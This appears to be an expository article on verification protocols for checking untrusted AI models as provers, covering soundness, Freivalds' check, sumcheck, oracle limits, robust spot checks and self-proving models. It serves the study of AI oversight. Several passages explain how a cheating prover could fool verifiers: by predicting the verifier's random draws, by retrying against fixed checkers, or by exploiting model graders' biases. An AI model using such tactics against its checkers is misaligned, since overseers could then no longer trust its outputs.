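# Verification Protocols for Untrusted AI Models and Their Soundness Guarantees

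## What a checking protocol promises, and against whom

A verification protocol is a procedure that a party with limited resources, the verifier, uses to decide whether to accept a claim from a more capable party it does not trust, the prover. In AI, the prover is a model that gives an answer and argues for it, and the verifier is a program, a weaker model or a person. The verifier lacks the resources or ability to repeat the prover's work, so checking the claim must take fewer resources than that work did.

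Computer scientists developed the theory of such protocols in the 1980s, with ordinary computers in mind. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, describes the standard setting. A client sends a program and an input to a remote server, which returns an output with evidence that it is right. The client then accepts or rejects the output. Two of the survey's requirements apply unchanged to AI: the client must gain something by the arrangement, and nobody may assume that the server follows the protocol.

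AI researchers took up the theory because people can no longer check everything that models produce. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma in it can cost millions, yet no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for every training example. With a good protocol, a few expert judgments would replace a full reading. How reliable the result is depends on which provers the protocol's guarantee covers.

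### Completeness and soundness

A verifier's completeness error is the probability that it rejects a true claim defended by an honest prover. Its soundness error is the highest probability that it accepts a false claim, over all the provers that the guarantee covers. Neither number means much alone, because a verifier can have zero soundness error by rejecting everything, or zero completeness error by accepting everything.

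The two definitions treat provers differently, and Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, write out the order of the quantifiers. Fix the verifier V first, and let c and s be the two errors. Then:

- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every true claim, V accepts with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: for every prover P* and every false claim, V accepts with probability at most s.

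One honest prover has to succeed on all the true claims, while every covered prover has to fail on all the false ones. V is fixed first, so a cheating prover may have studied V's program and may use a different trick for each claim. Only V's coin tosses are hidden from it. If a team tries ten tricks on a verifier and it catches all ten, the team has shown only that those ten provers fail, whereas the second line requires every covered prover to fail.

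Completeness guarantees only that a successful prover exists, so whether a particular model can succeed has to be measured. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 cases in which the claim is always true and the model has to convince a strict verifier of it, within limits on time and tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 62 of them on average over three runs, and in 21 of the 40 that take several rounds of questions and answers. A better model would fail less often without any change to the verifier, but the soundness error would stay the same because it depends on the verifier and the adversary model.

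### From unlimited cheats to random mistakes

The adversary model specifies which cheating provers a guarantee covers, including their computing power, knowledge and number of attempts. The strictest adversary model in use allows any strategy and unlimited computing power. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a guarantee against such provers statistical soundness.

Hidden randomness can protect a verifier even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as a classic example in Shu and colleagues illustrates. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, not just in the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks differ in structure, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they differ only in names, the shuffled copy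 carries no trace of which network it came from, so even the most powerful prover has only an even chance of answering correctly.

Computational soundness protects only against efficient provers, meaning those whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input. Convincing evidence for a false claim may exist, as long as any efficient prover has only a negligible probability of finding it. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, reserve the word "proof" for protocols with statistical soundness and call the computational kind "arguments", a notion they trace to Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau. One of their constructions illustrates the difference. The verifier draws a random puzzle that is hard to solve on average, and accepts either an ordinary proof of the claim or a solution to the puzzle. An honest prover ignores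 the puzzle. An efficient cheating prover gains nothing from it, but one with unlimited time can solve it whenever a solution exists, and can then convince the verifier of any false claim.

People accept the weaker guarantee because, under common cryptographic assumptions, an argument can be far shorter than the written proof it replaces. Proofs with statistical soundness cannot be that short in general, if widely held beliefs about hard problems are right. However, an argument's soundness depends on some problem being hard, so a new algorithm for that problem could make the argument unsound.

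In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and the guarantee holds against a cheating prover only if an opponent of comparable power is there to expose it. Chen and colleagues object that this may be unrealistic because it requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already weakened the equal-ability requirement with protocols in which an honest debater limited to polynomial computation can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computation. These protocols still require one honest debater, and their definitions give no guarantee when both are dishonest.

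Other guarantees hold only against a specified class of provers. Cryptographers study covert adversaries, who deviate from the protocol only where they expect to escape detection, and Woodcock and colleagues mention theorists who simplified a famous proof by assuming that the prover has a large but limited memory. Such a guarantee is only as good as the evidence that the actual prover belongs to the class, and that evidence is hard to get for a trained network whose workings nobody fully understands.

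Guarantees are weaker still when a result covers only the provers that one training run or one prompt happened to produce. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ran two stress tests in which they instructed a model to defend a wrong answer while a second model acted as the verifier. The verifier rejected most of the defences. This is useful evidence about those models under those instructions, but it doesn't show how well a model trained to beat the same verifier would do.

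At the far end, no opponent chooses mistakes to deceive the verifier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) starts with this case. The verifier receives step-by-step solutions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, some sound and some faulty, and must judge all but a small fraction of them correctly. The mistakes it faces are like the ones it learned from.

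Three further choices are independent of this scale. The most familiar is whether the guarantee holds for each claim or only on average. A worst-case guarantee, like the one that Zhang and colleagues prove, limits the chance of accepting any given false claim. An average-case guarantee of 1% is compatible with a verifier that is always wrong about one claim in a hundred. Balcan and colleagues define a stronger goal that combines the two, averaging over problems but taking the worst case over solutions, so that on most problems the verifier accepts no faulty solution. The other two choices are whether the prover gets one attempt or many, and whether the verifier draws fresh randomness for each check or applies a fixed test.

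### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose that a prover has multiplied two matrices A and B, each with 1000 rows and 1000 columns, and has returned a matrix C as the product. The verifier wants to know whether C really equals AB. The product has a million entries and each takes a thousand multiplications, so direct multiplication takes about a billion. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a far cheaper test:

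1. After receiving C, the verifier tosses a fair coin 1000 times and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr, and otherwise rejects.

The verifier saves work by computing A(Br), which equals (AB)r, so it never has to form AB. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) counts three products of a matrix with a column in each check. Each product takes a million multiplications, so a check takes about three million instead of a billion. Faster methods of matrix multiplication exist, but the number of operations in the best known one still grows roughly as n to the power 2.37, compared with n² for the check.

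If C is right, the two sides agree for every r, so the completeness error is zero. For a wrong C the soundness error is at most one half, and the proof, which Zhang and colleagues give in a few lines, is short. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero, say the one in row j and column k. The verifier is fooled only if Dr is zero everywhere, and in particular in row j, where its value is

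D_jk · r_k + (a sum that involves only the other coordinates of r).

Once all the coin tosses except the one for r_k are fixed, the sum in brackets is a fixed number. Changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes the total by D_jk, which is not zero, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. The coin for r_k is fair and independent of the others, so the probability that the total is zero is at most one half. This bound holds for every outcome of the other tosses, so it holds overall.

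The proof depends on the prover only through D and holds for every nonzero D, so unlimited computing power does not help the prover. The bound cannot be improved when each coin is 0 or 1, because if C has only one wrong entry, in column k, the check misses it exactly when r_k = 0, which happens half of the time.

The verifier can reduce the error of one half by repeating the check with new coin flips and accepting only if every run passes. A wrong C passes 20 independent checks with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million, and the checks take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the direct computation. Drawing the entries of r from a larger set also reduces the error. *Maverick* (2026), a proposal for outsourcing the running of language models, states the check over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division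 by a prime. By the same proof, at most one value of r_k fools the verifier, so the error of a single check is at most one divided by the size of the field. The amount of computation saved depends on the task, however. If the prover has multiplied a matrix by a single column, Freivalds' check takes about as much work as redoing the multiplication.

The verifier must draw r after the prover has committed to C. If the prover knows r in advance, it can look for a coordinate where r_k = 0 and write anything into column k of C, and the check will still pass. Any fixed test has this weakness. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) draws a comparison with an older method by Huang and Abraham, which detects faults by comparing checksums, or sums of matrix entries. Infinitely many error patterns leave all the checksums unchanged. The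 number of constraints grows in proportion to n while the number of entries grows as n², so larger matrices leave more room for such errors. A prover that knows which sums the verifier compares can choose errors that leave them unchanged.

### What repeated attempts do

A fixed checker is a program or trained model that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If such a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers drawn at random, it appears much better than a single Freivalds check, which has an error of one half.

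A prover may be allowed to try again whenever the checker rejects its answer. If its wrong answers are independent random draws, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Within 300 tries it is about 95%. A prover that already has a wrong answer that passes can submit it and succeed every time. The soundness error against such a prover is 1, even though a random wrong answer still passes only 1% of the time.

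Running the fixed checker twenty times does not fix this, because it returns the same verdict each time. Repeating Freivalds' check does help, because the one half is a probability over the verifier's coin flips and holds for each wrong C, so new flips give an independent chance of catching the same error. The fixed checker's 1% is a probability over wrong answers, and the prover chooses which answer to submit.

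Randomness alone does not make repeated checks reliable. A language model that grades answers may give different verdicts on different runs, but if some phrasing gets a false answer accepted nine times in ten, a majority vote over twenty runs will almost certainly accept it too. Zhang and colleagues point to known biases of model graders towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers, any of which a prover could exploit. Repetition needs a bound on the chance that each run accepts a false claim, and that bound must hold for every false claim, whatever happened in earlier runs.

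Feedback speeds up a model's search for a solution that passes the checker. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that learns from the checker which step of its reasoning was faulty, replaces that step and tries again until a solution passes. They call the simple kind of verifier "not secure against adaptive use" because repeated queries give the verifier more chances to accept an error, and because the revised solutions may no longer resemble those used to measure its error rate.

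Repeated attempts also raise a prover's chance of passing a randomized check with a wrong answer, but the verifier can offset this with little extra computation. Suppose the prover may submit one wrong matrix after another, and the verifier draws fresh columns for each. With 20 checks per attempt, the probability that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is below 0.1%. For a million attempts, it is about 61% if each has the full 2⁻²⁰ chance. With 40 checks per attempt, the probability for a million attempts falls below one in a million, and each verification still takes about an eighth of the computation of the direct multiplication. Ten more checks make up for roughly a thousandfold increase in the number of attempts. A verifier that reused its old columns would lose this protection, because its check would become a fixed test.

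Repeating the check here adds no risk of rejecting a correct product, because a correct product never fails. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that when an honest prover sometimes gives a poor reply, or a human verifier sometimes slips, each added check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. A true claim that passes each check independently with probability 99% passes all twenty checks only about 82% of the time. The verifier must then look for a number of checks that keeps the risks of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones both tolerable, and there may not be one.

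### The trusted base, the specification and the oracle

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For Freivalds' check, it includes the program that multiplies and compares, the processor that runs it, the memory that holds the three matrices, and the source of the coin tosses, which the prover must not be able to predict or influence. The arithmetic has to be exact, because rounding can make a correct product fail the comparison, and a tolerance for rounding lets small errors through. Computational soundness adds a mathematical assumption about which problems are hard. Other methods have a much larger trusted base. Woodcock and colleagues describe schemes in which a security chip inside the server signs each result. The client can check the signature but not the result, so it has to trust the chip. Another method sends the same job to several servers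 and compares the answers, which assumes that the servers do not fail together. Woodcock and colleagues consider this assumption invalid for cloud services, which often run on the same hardware and software.

The specification is the exact statement that the verifier checks, and it may differ from what people meant. Freivalds' check establishes that C = AB. If someone loaded the wrong matrix as A, the check will still confirm the useless product, with an error probability below one in a million. Woodcock and colleagues distinguish verifiable computation, which checks whether a server faithfully ran a given program, from program verification, which checks whether the program meets a higher-level description. Solving one of these problems does not help with the other. Claims in ordinary language must also be translated into formal statements before a machine can check them exactly. Balcan and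 colleagues note that this translation can be hard for current language models, and Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may fail to match the informal claim. The soundness error does not cover that mismatch, because it only measures mistakes about the statement the verifier received.

Many questions people ask AI models, such as whether a contract clause is fair, have no formal specification. Theorists handle these by modelling human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. In the version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a question is a string of bits, and the oracle returns a one-bit answer in a single step. The oracle may be deterministic, with one fixed answer to each question, or stochastic, with an independent random answer each time. When the prover consults the oracle, this represents a model predicting what a person would say, but when the verifier consults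 it, an actual person has to be asked. The number of questions the verifier asks therefore measures how much human labour the protocol needs. Chen and colleagues also let the oracle represent an external database, such as the web.

The oracle model rules out the best-known interactive proofs for general computations, because they rely on an explicit description of every step and an oracle provides none. A protocol that still works when the computation consults an oracle is said to relativize, and Chen and colleagues cite a theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can do so for all computations. Intuitively, the final result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers, in which case the verifier would have to check them all. The model also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so if human raters share a mistaken belief or are misled by a smoothly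 written clause, the protocol will pass on their mistake without any change in its soundness error. By contrast, in the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the truth of a claim does not depend on the person who checks it, and the error bound separately accounts for the chance that this person makes a mistake.

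## Proofs that a computation was done correctly

Freivalds' check works only for matrix products, but its principle, a random test that a wrong answer rarely passes, extends to nearly any program. The classical protocols for this are statistically sound, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can rarely get a wrong answer accepted.

### The sumcheck protocol

The building block is the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a polynomial's values, over all inputs made of zeros and ones, add up to a stated total. A polynomial in n variables has 2ⁿ such inputs, so adding the values directly quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

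One example is the polynomial p(x, y, z) = x² + 2xy + 3yz over the field of 101 elements, where every number stands for its remainder after division by 101. Its values at the eight inputs add up to 14. An honest prover defends this total in three rounds, and the verifier's random draws in this example are 5, 7 and 10.

1. The prover sends q₁(X) = 4X² + 4X + 3, which is the sum of p(X, y, z) over the four choices of y and z. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 3 + 11 = 14 and then draws 5. The prover must now show that the values p(5, y, z) add up to q₁(5) = 123, which is 22 modulo 101.
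2. The prover sends q₂(Y) = 23Y + 50, the sum of p(5, Y, z) over the two choices of z. The verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 50 + 73 = 123, again 22, and draws 7. The remaining claim is that p(5, 7, 0) + p(5, 7, 1) equals q₂(7) = 211, which is 9.
3. The prover sends q₃(Z) = 21Z + 95, which is p(5, 7, Z). The verifier checks that q₃(0) + q₃(1) = 95 + 116 = 211, again 9, and draws 10. The remaining claim is that p(5, 7, 10) equals q₃(10) = 305, which is 2.

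The verifier then computes p(5, 7, 10) itself, gets 2, and accepts. Each round removed one variable from the claim, and the verifier evaluated p only once.

Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 15. If it sends the true q₁, the verifier's first check fails. It must send some other polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, and its best choice agrees with the true one at as many points as possible. If the verifier draws a point of agreement, the remaining claim is true, and the prover can behave honestly from then on. With the same draws as before, a run might look like this:

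| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Draw | Value claimed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4X² + 4X + 3 | 3X² + 6X + 3 | 5 | 7 | 22 |
| 2 | 23Y + 50 | 15Y² − 7Y + 50 | 7 | 29 | 9 |
| 3 | 21Z + 95 | −20Z² + 61Z + 95 | 10 | 18 | 2 |

Every polynomial the prover sends passes the verifier's check on its sum, and each agrees with the true polynomial at 0 and 2. None of the verifier's random draws is 0 or 2, so the prover claims that p(5, 7, 10) is 18. The verifier computes 2 and rejects. The verifier would have accepted the false claim if any of the three draws had been 0 or 2, which happens with probability 1 − (99/101)³, or 5.8%.

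The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let the polynomial have n variables and degree d, and let |F| be the number of elements in the field. As long as the current claim is false, the prover must send a polynomial that differs from the true one. The difference has degree at most d, so it has at most d roots, and the verifier draws one of them with probability at most d/|F|. Any other draw leaves the prover with another false claim. If its luck never comes, it finishes with a false claim about a single value of p, which the verifier computes for itself. Adding the probabilities over the n rounds, the derivation that *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) describes as the usual one, gives

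soundness error ≤ n · d / |F|.

For the example, the bound is 3 · 2/101, or 5.9%, so the lying prover in the table comes close to the maximum. In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the bound is 6/2⁶¹, roughly 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The larger field matters even more for long sums. A polynomial of degree 2 in 40 variables has about a trillion inputs, yet the verifier checks only 40 short polynomials and evaluates p once. The bound is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the large field, but 79% in the field of 101.

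The verifier must also check the degree of each polynomial it receives. Without that check, a lying prover could add 1 − X¹⁰⁰ to the true q₁. In the field of 101 elements, this expression equals 1 at X = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so the first sum comes out as 15, and the verifier can catch the lie only if it draws 0. As in Freivalds' check, the prover must not know a draw before it sends the corresponding polynomial, because it could then choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point. The verifier can reveal each draw once it has received the polynomial.

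Anyone relying on these protocols must also trust the soundness proof, and such proofs have contained mistakes. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) list several faulty proof systems, including one whose published cheating probability was too low and one whose flaw affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. They therefore proved the sumcheck protocol's soundness bound in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

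### From sums to whole computations

To apply sumcheck to logic, a verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false. "A and B" becomes the product ab, and "not A" becomes 1 − a. A formula then becomes a polynomial whose sum over all inputs is the number of inputs that make the formula true. If the field is large enough, a prover can use sumcheck to show that this number is zero.

Claims of that kind often have no known short written proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* gives the example of the claim that no route through a network visits every point exactly once. If such a route exists, anyone can check it, but nobody knows a short written proof that none exists, though an interactive proof can establish this.

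In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that the problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a single untrusted prover (IP) are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). This theorem, IP = PSPACE, means that a verifier can check computations that would take it exponentially long to run.

However, the theorem allows the honest prover to take exponential time, and a protocol that needs this much work is of little use. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem in 2008 with a protocol for delegated computation. They represent the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers, and encode the values in each layer as a polynomial. Each value in a layer can be written as a sum over values in the layer below, so sumcheck can reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the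 next. The parties work from the output down to the input, which the verifier holds and can evaluate by itself.

The honest prover's work grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit. For a soundness error of 2^−σ, the verifier's work grows roughly as σ times the sum of the input length and the number of layers (the depth), ignoring factors that grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The verifier saves a great deal of work on a billion operations arranged in a hundred layers, but nothing if they form a single chain in which each operation depends on the one before. The circuit must also be regular enough to have a short description, because reading a billion separate instructions would cancel the verifier's savings. The guarantee still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

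### Why the method fails with a human or the web

Sumcheck ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point of the field. The verifier can do this for a program because every step of the program translates into arithmetic. A person can say whether clause 5 of a contract is fair, but can't give the value at (5, 7, 10) of a polynomial that encodes their judgment. Web searches have the same limitation. For this reason, the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, although the corresponding theorem does for debate, which adds a second prover. Chen and colleagues cite researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute who consider an interactive proof irrelevant to AI safety unless it relativizes.

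A cleverer translation would not solve the problem. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer if the query is repeated. They proved that for some computations of t steps, the verifier's number of oracle queries cannot grow more slowly than t. The verifier can already achieve t queries by repeating the whole computation.

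A small example shows why. Suppose that a computation asks a random oracle 1000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even, and that the verifier asks only 50 of them. A cheating prover picks one question at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise acts exactly as an honest prover would. Unless the verifier asks the oracle that question, everything it sees is consistent with a true claim. Because the oracle's answers are random, the prover's messages don't reveal which one it changed, so the verifier asks that question with probability at most 50/1000. If the verifier always accepts true claims, it accepts this false one at least 95% of the time.

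This reasoning does not depend on the number of messages, so the theorem covers interactive arguments as well as single messages. The theorem also holds when soundness is required only against provers with limited time (computational soundness), because the cheating prover does hardly more work than the honest one.

Barbara and colleagues proved a second result about claims that something exists, such as a solution to a puzzle. In the trivial protocol, the prover sends the solution, and in general no argument can be substantially shorter than that. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) explains the hard case with a table of random bits from the oracle. The table has m columns and 2^m rows, each labelled with a different string of m bits, and the prover claims that some row contains only zeros. A cheating prover can choose a row at random and act as if it were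 all zeros. To detect the lie, the verifier must look at that row, so it needs the row's label. A random label of m bits cannot be conveyed in a message much shorter than m bits.

A random oracle is an extreme case because none of its answers reveals anything about the others, whereas human judgments follow patterns. Barbara and colleagues point out that if an oracle is easy to learn, the parties can replace it with a learned program and use an ordinary protocol. The guarantee would then apply to the program's answers, and someone would still have to show that they match the person's. The theorem also does not rule out protocols that make assumptions about the computation or the oracle.

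### Spot checks on a robust computation

In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues found two such assumptions that allow a single prover. The first is that the computation is what they call ε-robust, meaning that on every input, the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose a computation queries an oracle 10,000 times and is robust for ε = 5%. The prover runs it and lists every query with its answer. The verifier picks 90 entries at random and checks their answers against the real oracle. If more than 5% of the listed answers are wrong, the probability that all 90 checks miss them is at most 0.95⁹⁰, just under 1%. If at most 5% are wrong, robustness ensures that they do not affect the output. The same 90 checks would be enough for a million queries.

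The verifier must also confirm that the listed answers lead to the claimed output, without reading the whole list. Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, whose verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. It rejects with high probability any input that is far from every acceptable one, but it may accept an unacceptable input that is close to an acceptable one. Robustness makes this weaker guarantee sufficient. When the claim is false, changing at most a fraction ε of the true list's entries cannot lead to acceptance, so the true list is far from every acceptable one.

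A proximity proof assumes that the verifier can read the input reliably, but here the verifier has to get each entry from the untrusted prover. It can check an answer with one query to the oracle, but it must also know that the computation would have sent the oracle that question. If all the questions depend only on the original input, they can be computed without the oracle, so the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can prove that they are correct.

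Many computations are adaptive, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, someone reviewing a contract might ask whether a clause limits liability and, only if it does, whether the limit is fair. If the verifier runs a second proximity proof to check that the later questions follow from the first list of answers, the proof shows only that they follow from some list close to the true one. This is not enough, because changing one answer may lead to entirely different questions. The prover can wait until it learns which entries the verifier will check, and then choose a convenient version of the second list. The first proximity proof then loses its guarantee, which assumes that the input stays fixed throughout.

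Chen and colleagues repair this by making the prover send a checksum of each level's list before the first proximity proof starts. They take the checksums from error-correcting codes and make them long enough that two different lists, each differing from the true list in at most ρ places, never have the same checksum. The checksum is linear, so if two such lists had the same checksum, their difference would have checksum zero. That difference has at most 2ρ nonzero entries, but in the chosen code every nonzero list with checksum zero has at least 2ρ + 1.

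Each proximity proof now also confirms that the lists match their checksums. At most one list close to the true first list can match the checksums, and the prover can no longer adapt the second list to the verifier's questions. The same reasoning shows that the second list is fixed, then the third and so on. Some entries in these lists may still be false, but the protocol limits their total share to ε. No step relies on a cryptographic assumption, so the soundness is statistical.

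The length of the checksums and the verifier's running time both grow with ε times the number of questions, even though the verifier asks the oracle far fewer questions. This trade-off may be worthwhile when the oracle is a person and a machine does the rest of the verifier's work.

The protocol is simpler with computational soundness. The prover compresses its whole list into a short hash and uses Joe Kilian's cryptographic argument to show that it knows a list that matches the hash and makes the computation accept. The verifier then requests 2/ε random entries and asks the oracle the questions in them. If the hash function is secure, an efficient prover cannot find a second list with the same hash, but a prover with unlimited time could find one and show whichever entries suit it.

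### Oracles with algebraic structure, and oracles that sign

The second assumption is about the oracle and requires no robustness. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large field, and that the verifier may query it at any point of that field. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. It uses Kilian's argument to show that the computation accepts with these answers. The verifier draws a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and makes one query to check that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u). If any answer is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial and agrees with it at only a few points, as in sumcheck.

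Their results compare as follows. The soundness error is 2^−σ, d is the number of levels of questions, D is the circuit depth, and n is the input length. The entries omit constant factors, and those marked "about" also omit logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Soundness | Oracle queries by the verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, non-adaptive questions | Statistical | σ/ε | about D |
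| Robust computation, adaptive questions | Statistical | about σd/ε | about dD |
| Robust computation, adaptive questions | Computational, error at most 1/2 | 1/ε | constant |
| Any computation of polynomial size, low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | log n |

The last row needs only one query, but it is hard to see how a person could answer it, because a random point of the field corresponds to no meaningful question. A database is more promising, because a standard construction turns any database into a low-degree polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point generally depends on every entry, so a trusted party would have to hold a complete copy of the database, calculate the value, and recalculate it whenever the contents change.

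Chiesa and colleagues avoid both assumptions by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The prover keeps the signed answers and proves that they are validly signed and make the computation accept. Checking a signature is ordinary computation, so the verifier does not need to query the oracle. The method works for every computation with every oracle, if the hash functions are secure and whoever holds the signing key signs only genuine answers. The method is practical for a database on trusted hardware. With a human oracle, it saves no human labour, because the person must answer every query the computation makes and sign each answer. The protocols for robust computations need the person to answer only the questions the verifier selects.

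### How robust are human judgments?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistakes can overturn is not very meaningful. This is a good reason to design robust procedures, but it doesn't show that existing ones are robust. Chen and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

The paper's own example of a legal contract is not robust in its simplest form. Suppose a contract has 1000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is correct. If one passage is bad, a single false answer about it changes the verdict, so the review is robust only for ε below 1/1000. The verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε queries, as many as a full reading. If it wrongly assumes robustness at 5% and makes 90 random checks, it misses the bad passage and accepts the contract 91% of the time.

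The authors suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works against scattered mistakes, since 51 out of 101 people will rarely make the same error independently. But robustness must hold for the worst placement of false answers, because the prover decides where to lie. If 101 people judge each of the 1000 passages, there are 101,000 answers, and 51 false ones about the bad passage are enough to reverse the verdict. That is 0.05% of the total, half the share needed without redundancy. The verifier would need about 2000 queries, more than the number of passages. More elaborate redundancy might do better, and Chen and colleagues list a theory of it among their open problems.

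The assumption is more plausible where many judgments carry equal weight. If 60% of 10,000 people prefer one answer to another, more than 1,000 replies would have to change to reverse the result. But if the share is 50.1%, 11 changed replies are enough, so a majority vote is not robust on every input. With a 60% majority, the verifier could do without a prover by polling a few hundred people at random. The protocols would be most useful for long computations with many intermediate steps whose results would stay the same even if a few answers anywhere in the computation were wrong. Nobody has yet shown which real oversight tasks have this property.

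When a computation is not robust, the verifier gets no warning and may accept a false claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a debate protocol that relies on a comparable stability assumption but fails more safely, returning no answer when the assumption does not hold. Debate research also uses a generalization of robustness called fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a conclusion flips when a few of its supporting sub-claims are wrong.

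All these protocols also require a description of the computation that the prover claims to have performed. For a contract review, somebody must specify which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open what a verifier could do when people cannot write such a description because they do not know how to do the task themselves.

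## Models trained to prove their own answers

The protocols for delegated computation establish that a prover ran an agreed program on an agreed input. For a neural network, such a proof would show only that the answer came from the network, and the network may be wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose checking the answer itself. They train what they call a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct.

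If a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, a student who asks it one question cannot tell whether that answer is correct. A verifier with a low soundness error can check that particular answer.

### A worst-case verifier and an average-case model

Suppose every question x has exactly one correct answer. The verifier V receives x and a proposed answer y, exchanges messages with the prover, and accepts or rejects. Amit and colleagues require V to have, in the worst case, a completeness error of zero and a soundness error of at most s against provers with unlimited computing power.

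A trained model will not match the honest prover on every question, so Amit and colleagues measure how often it succeeds. A model's verifiability is

Pr[V accepts the model's answer after questioning the model],

where the probability is over questions drawn from a stated distribution and over the random choices of the model and V. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β.

The worst-case and average-case guarantees can coexist because only the definition of verifiability depends on the model's parameters. Soundness holds for every prover, so it covers the model before, during and after training, even if training goes badly. Training can change how often the model convinces V, but it cannot push V's probability of accepting a wrong answer above s.

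The distribution of questions affects only verifiability. If users ask unfamiliar questions, or an opponent picks questions that the model handles badly, V will reject more often, but its soundness error stays the same.

High verifiability implies high accuracy. The verifier V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a β-self-proving model must answer correctly with probability at least β − s. The converse does not hold, because a model can answer nearly every question correctly without being able to prove any of its answers.

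### Two ways to train the prover

V is a fast program, so the trainer can run it as often as necessary. But V need not be differentiable, so the trainer cannot work backwards through it to find which parameter changes would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Amit and colleagues give two ways to train the model without differentiating V.

Transcript learning starts from conversations that V accepted, each with a question, its correct answer, V's queries and the prover's replies. The model learns to predict the answer and replies token by token. Each update increases, on average, the probability that the model reproduces them exactly. The model's verifiability is at least this high, because V accepts the recorded replies and may accept others too.

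Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning can reach an expected verifiability of 1 − ε. The number of transcripts it needs grows as C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens in the conversation. The proof assumes that the probability of reproducing a transcript is a concave function of the parameters, which is not true of deep networks in general. Still, the dependence on C suggests that shorter proofs are easier to learn.

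The trainer also needs a source of accepted conversations. If the honest prover is efficient, as in the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the trainer can run it. Otherwise the trainer may be able to work backwards from a proof to a question. For example, suppose the model should produce prime numbers p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, so the trainer chooses the factors first, multiplies them, adds 1 and tests whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general skill.

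In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model answers a question and replies to V's queries, and the trainer makes that behaviour more likely if V accepts. This requires no recorded conversations. On average, the updates follow the gradient of the model's verifiability. A model that never convinces V learns nothing this way, so the trainer first uses transcript learning to get some successes. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method.

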